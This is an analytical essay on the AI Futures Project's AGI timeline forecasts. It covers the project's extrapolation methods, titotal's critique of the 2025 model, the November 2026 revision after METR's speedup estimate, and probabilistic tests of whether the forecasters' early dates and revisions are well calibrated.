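Another of the model's inputs is the time horizon that the milestone requires, and no record of forecasting METR's trend can test it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, one expert gave an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 working hours for the 2025 version of the model. The upper limit is eight doublings above the lower one. At seven months per doubling, the two limits put the milestone more than four and a half years apart, even if the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly.

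*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two other methods the group added in August 2026. One extrapolates revenue and the other coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

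This method is less sensitive to its parameters. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to late 2027. A current uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, moves it to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. However, he had chosen the parameters for all three by judgment, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

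### Criticism of the 2025 version

The model published with AI 2027 forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The best-known criticism of it is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. titotal objected that many curves fit the time-horizon data, that the model gave too much weight to accelerating growth, and that it fitted the past poorly when started from earlier dates. titotal also thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support.

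The modellers agreed about the many curves, but argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI dates anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They defended accelerating growth by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate never reaches. If such an AI is possible, this is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, so the parameter remains very uncertain.

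They blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a coding error. After they corrected this and other problems, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Parameter ranges can't account for coding mistakes. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes by judgment, setting his own median at 2030 when the model's output was December 2028.

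### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, the group moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

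Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. If the estimate is right, the outcome was above the model's central 90% interval. This short-range failure bears directly on the group's AGI forecast, which uses the same model. But the outcome is very uncertain, since applying the 80% share to METR's whole range, on a logarithmic scale, gives a speedup from AI between 1.2 and 2.4.

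All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

One method was to keep only the model's simulations that matched the estimated speedup. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. Since few of the original simulations had reached a speedup of 1.7, these results depend heavily on the extremes of parameter ranges that people chose by judgment.

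A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it included parameter uncertainty. Other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028, so the choice of method moved the central date more than parameter uncertainty did. However, parameter uncertainty mainly affects an interval's width.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the METR estimate concerns AI research and doesn't show that automating that research would quickly lead to TED-AI, which may need data from many other fields. He thought Anthropic had probably increased the computing power it used for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusted informal staff polls in which reported speedups reached 12 times, because OpenAI researchers' answers to a different question implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

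In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier.

### Checking whether early dates pass

Researchers can test the early part of an AGI forecast before AGI arrives. If a forecaster's 10th percentile date passes without AGI, that is slight evidence that the forecast was too early, because a correct forecast would produce this result 90% of the time. Collecting more forecasts of the same milestone doesn't help much, since they all share one outcome.

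In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, which is hard to resolve precisely. If the year ended without it, he would have given 91% to what happened, and a rival who gave "things going crazy" a 1% chance would have given 99%, so the evidence would favour the rival by a factor of only 1.09. Lifland's 10th percentile for an Automated Coder is mid-2027, which hasn't passed yet.

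The November forecasts will provide a stronger test. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5%. The evidence will favour the first forecaster by a factor of ten if TED-AI arrives in time, and the second by a factor of 1.9 if it doesn't. The test would have no result if AI development were deliberately slowed, because the forecasts assume no such slowdown.

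A single outcome can also make a flawed model score better than its corrected version. The 2025 model with the coding error gave a higher probability to a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 than the corrected version did, so it would score better if that happened.

### Checking whether revisions are too large

Another test uses only the forecaster's changes of mind. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gives to a fixed event, such as TED-AI before 2028, and let $q$ be the probability after some new information. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a forecaster who updates correctly should on average become more certain by as much as the forecast moves:

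$$E\left[(q-p)^2\right]=E\left[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\right].$$

$p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty, and is largest when $p$ is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. The equation holds because a calibrated forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, so the average of $q$ is $p$. Both sides then equal the average of $q^2$ minus $p^2$.

The uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the squared revisions should add up to the initial $p(1-p)$ on average. For a forecast that starts at 25%, this is about 0.19. A higher average across many forecasts would suggest that the forecasters overreact to news or that their initial probabilities were too extreme.

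According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23% in August. If he then raised it to 50%, the middle of the group's November range, his squared revisions would add up to 0.07, while his uncertainty would have risen by 0.06 instead of falling. At face value, this would mean he revised his forecast too much.

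However, the test can't distinguish a justified revision from an overreaction when there is only one large revision. For a single change from $p$ to $q$, the left side of the equation minus the right side, before averaging, is $(q-p)(1-2p)$. Starting from 23%, this is positive for every increase and negative for every decrease, however good the reasons for the change, so a positive value shows only that the forecast went up.

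A rise to 50% isn't very surprising for a calibrated forecaster either. Only 23% of the forecasts that start at 23% should come true, and half of those that reach 50% should come true, so up to 46% can reach 50% at some point. By the same reasoning, at most 35% can reach 65%, the top of the group's range.

A longer record is more informative. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's past views. He gave a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 in 2021, and about 20% in July 2022. By January 2026 his median for TED-AI was the start of 2035, which implies slightly more than 50% by 2036. The squares of these two revisions add up to about 0.10. The expected total for a calibrated forecast that starts at 10% is 0.09, and the outcome is still unknown. A calibrated forecast would rise from 10% to 50% at most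 a fifth of the time.

This is mild evidence that Lifland's 2021 forecast was too confident that AGI was far away. The evidence is mild because the milestone changed from transformative AI to TED-AI, and because his 2021 numbers largely followed someone else's.

Most of the group's published history consists of medians, which the test can't use directly. For example, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but the change in the probability of any fixed date depends on the rest of his distribution. Some revisions before August 2026 may also partly reflect different readings of the question, because the group hadn't yet settled whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

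The group tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. If each member gave probabilities for the same fixed milestones and dates every time, a tester could add up many revisions. The revisions still wouldn't be independent, because a single report can change every member's forecast at once, as METR's did in November.
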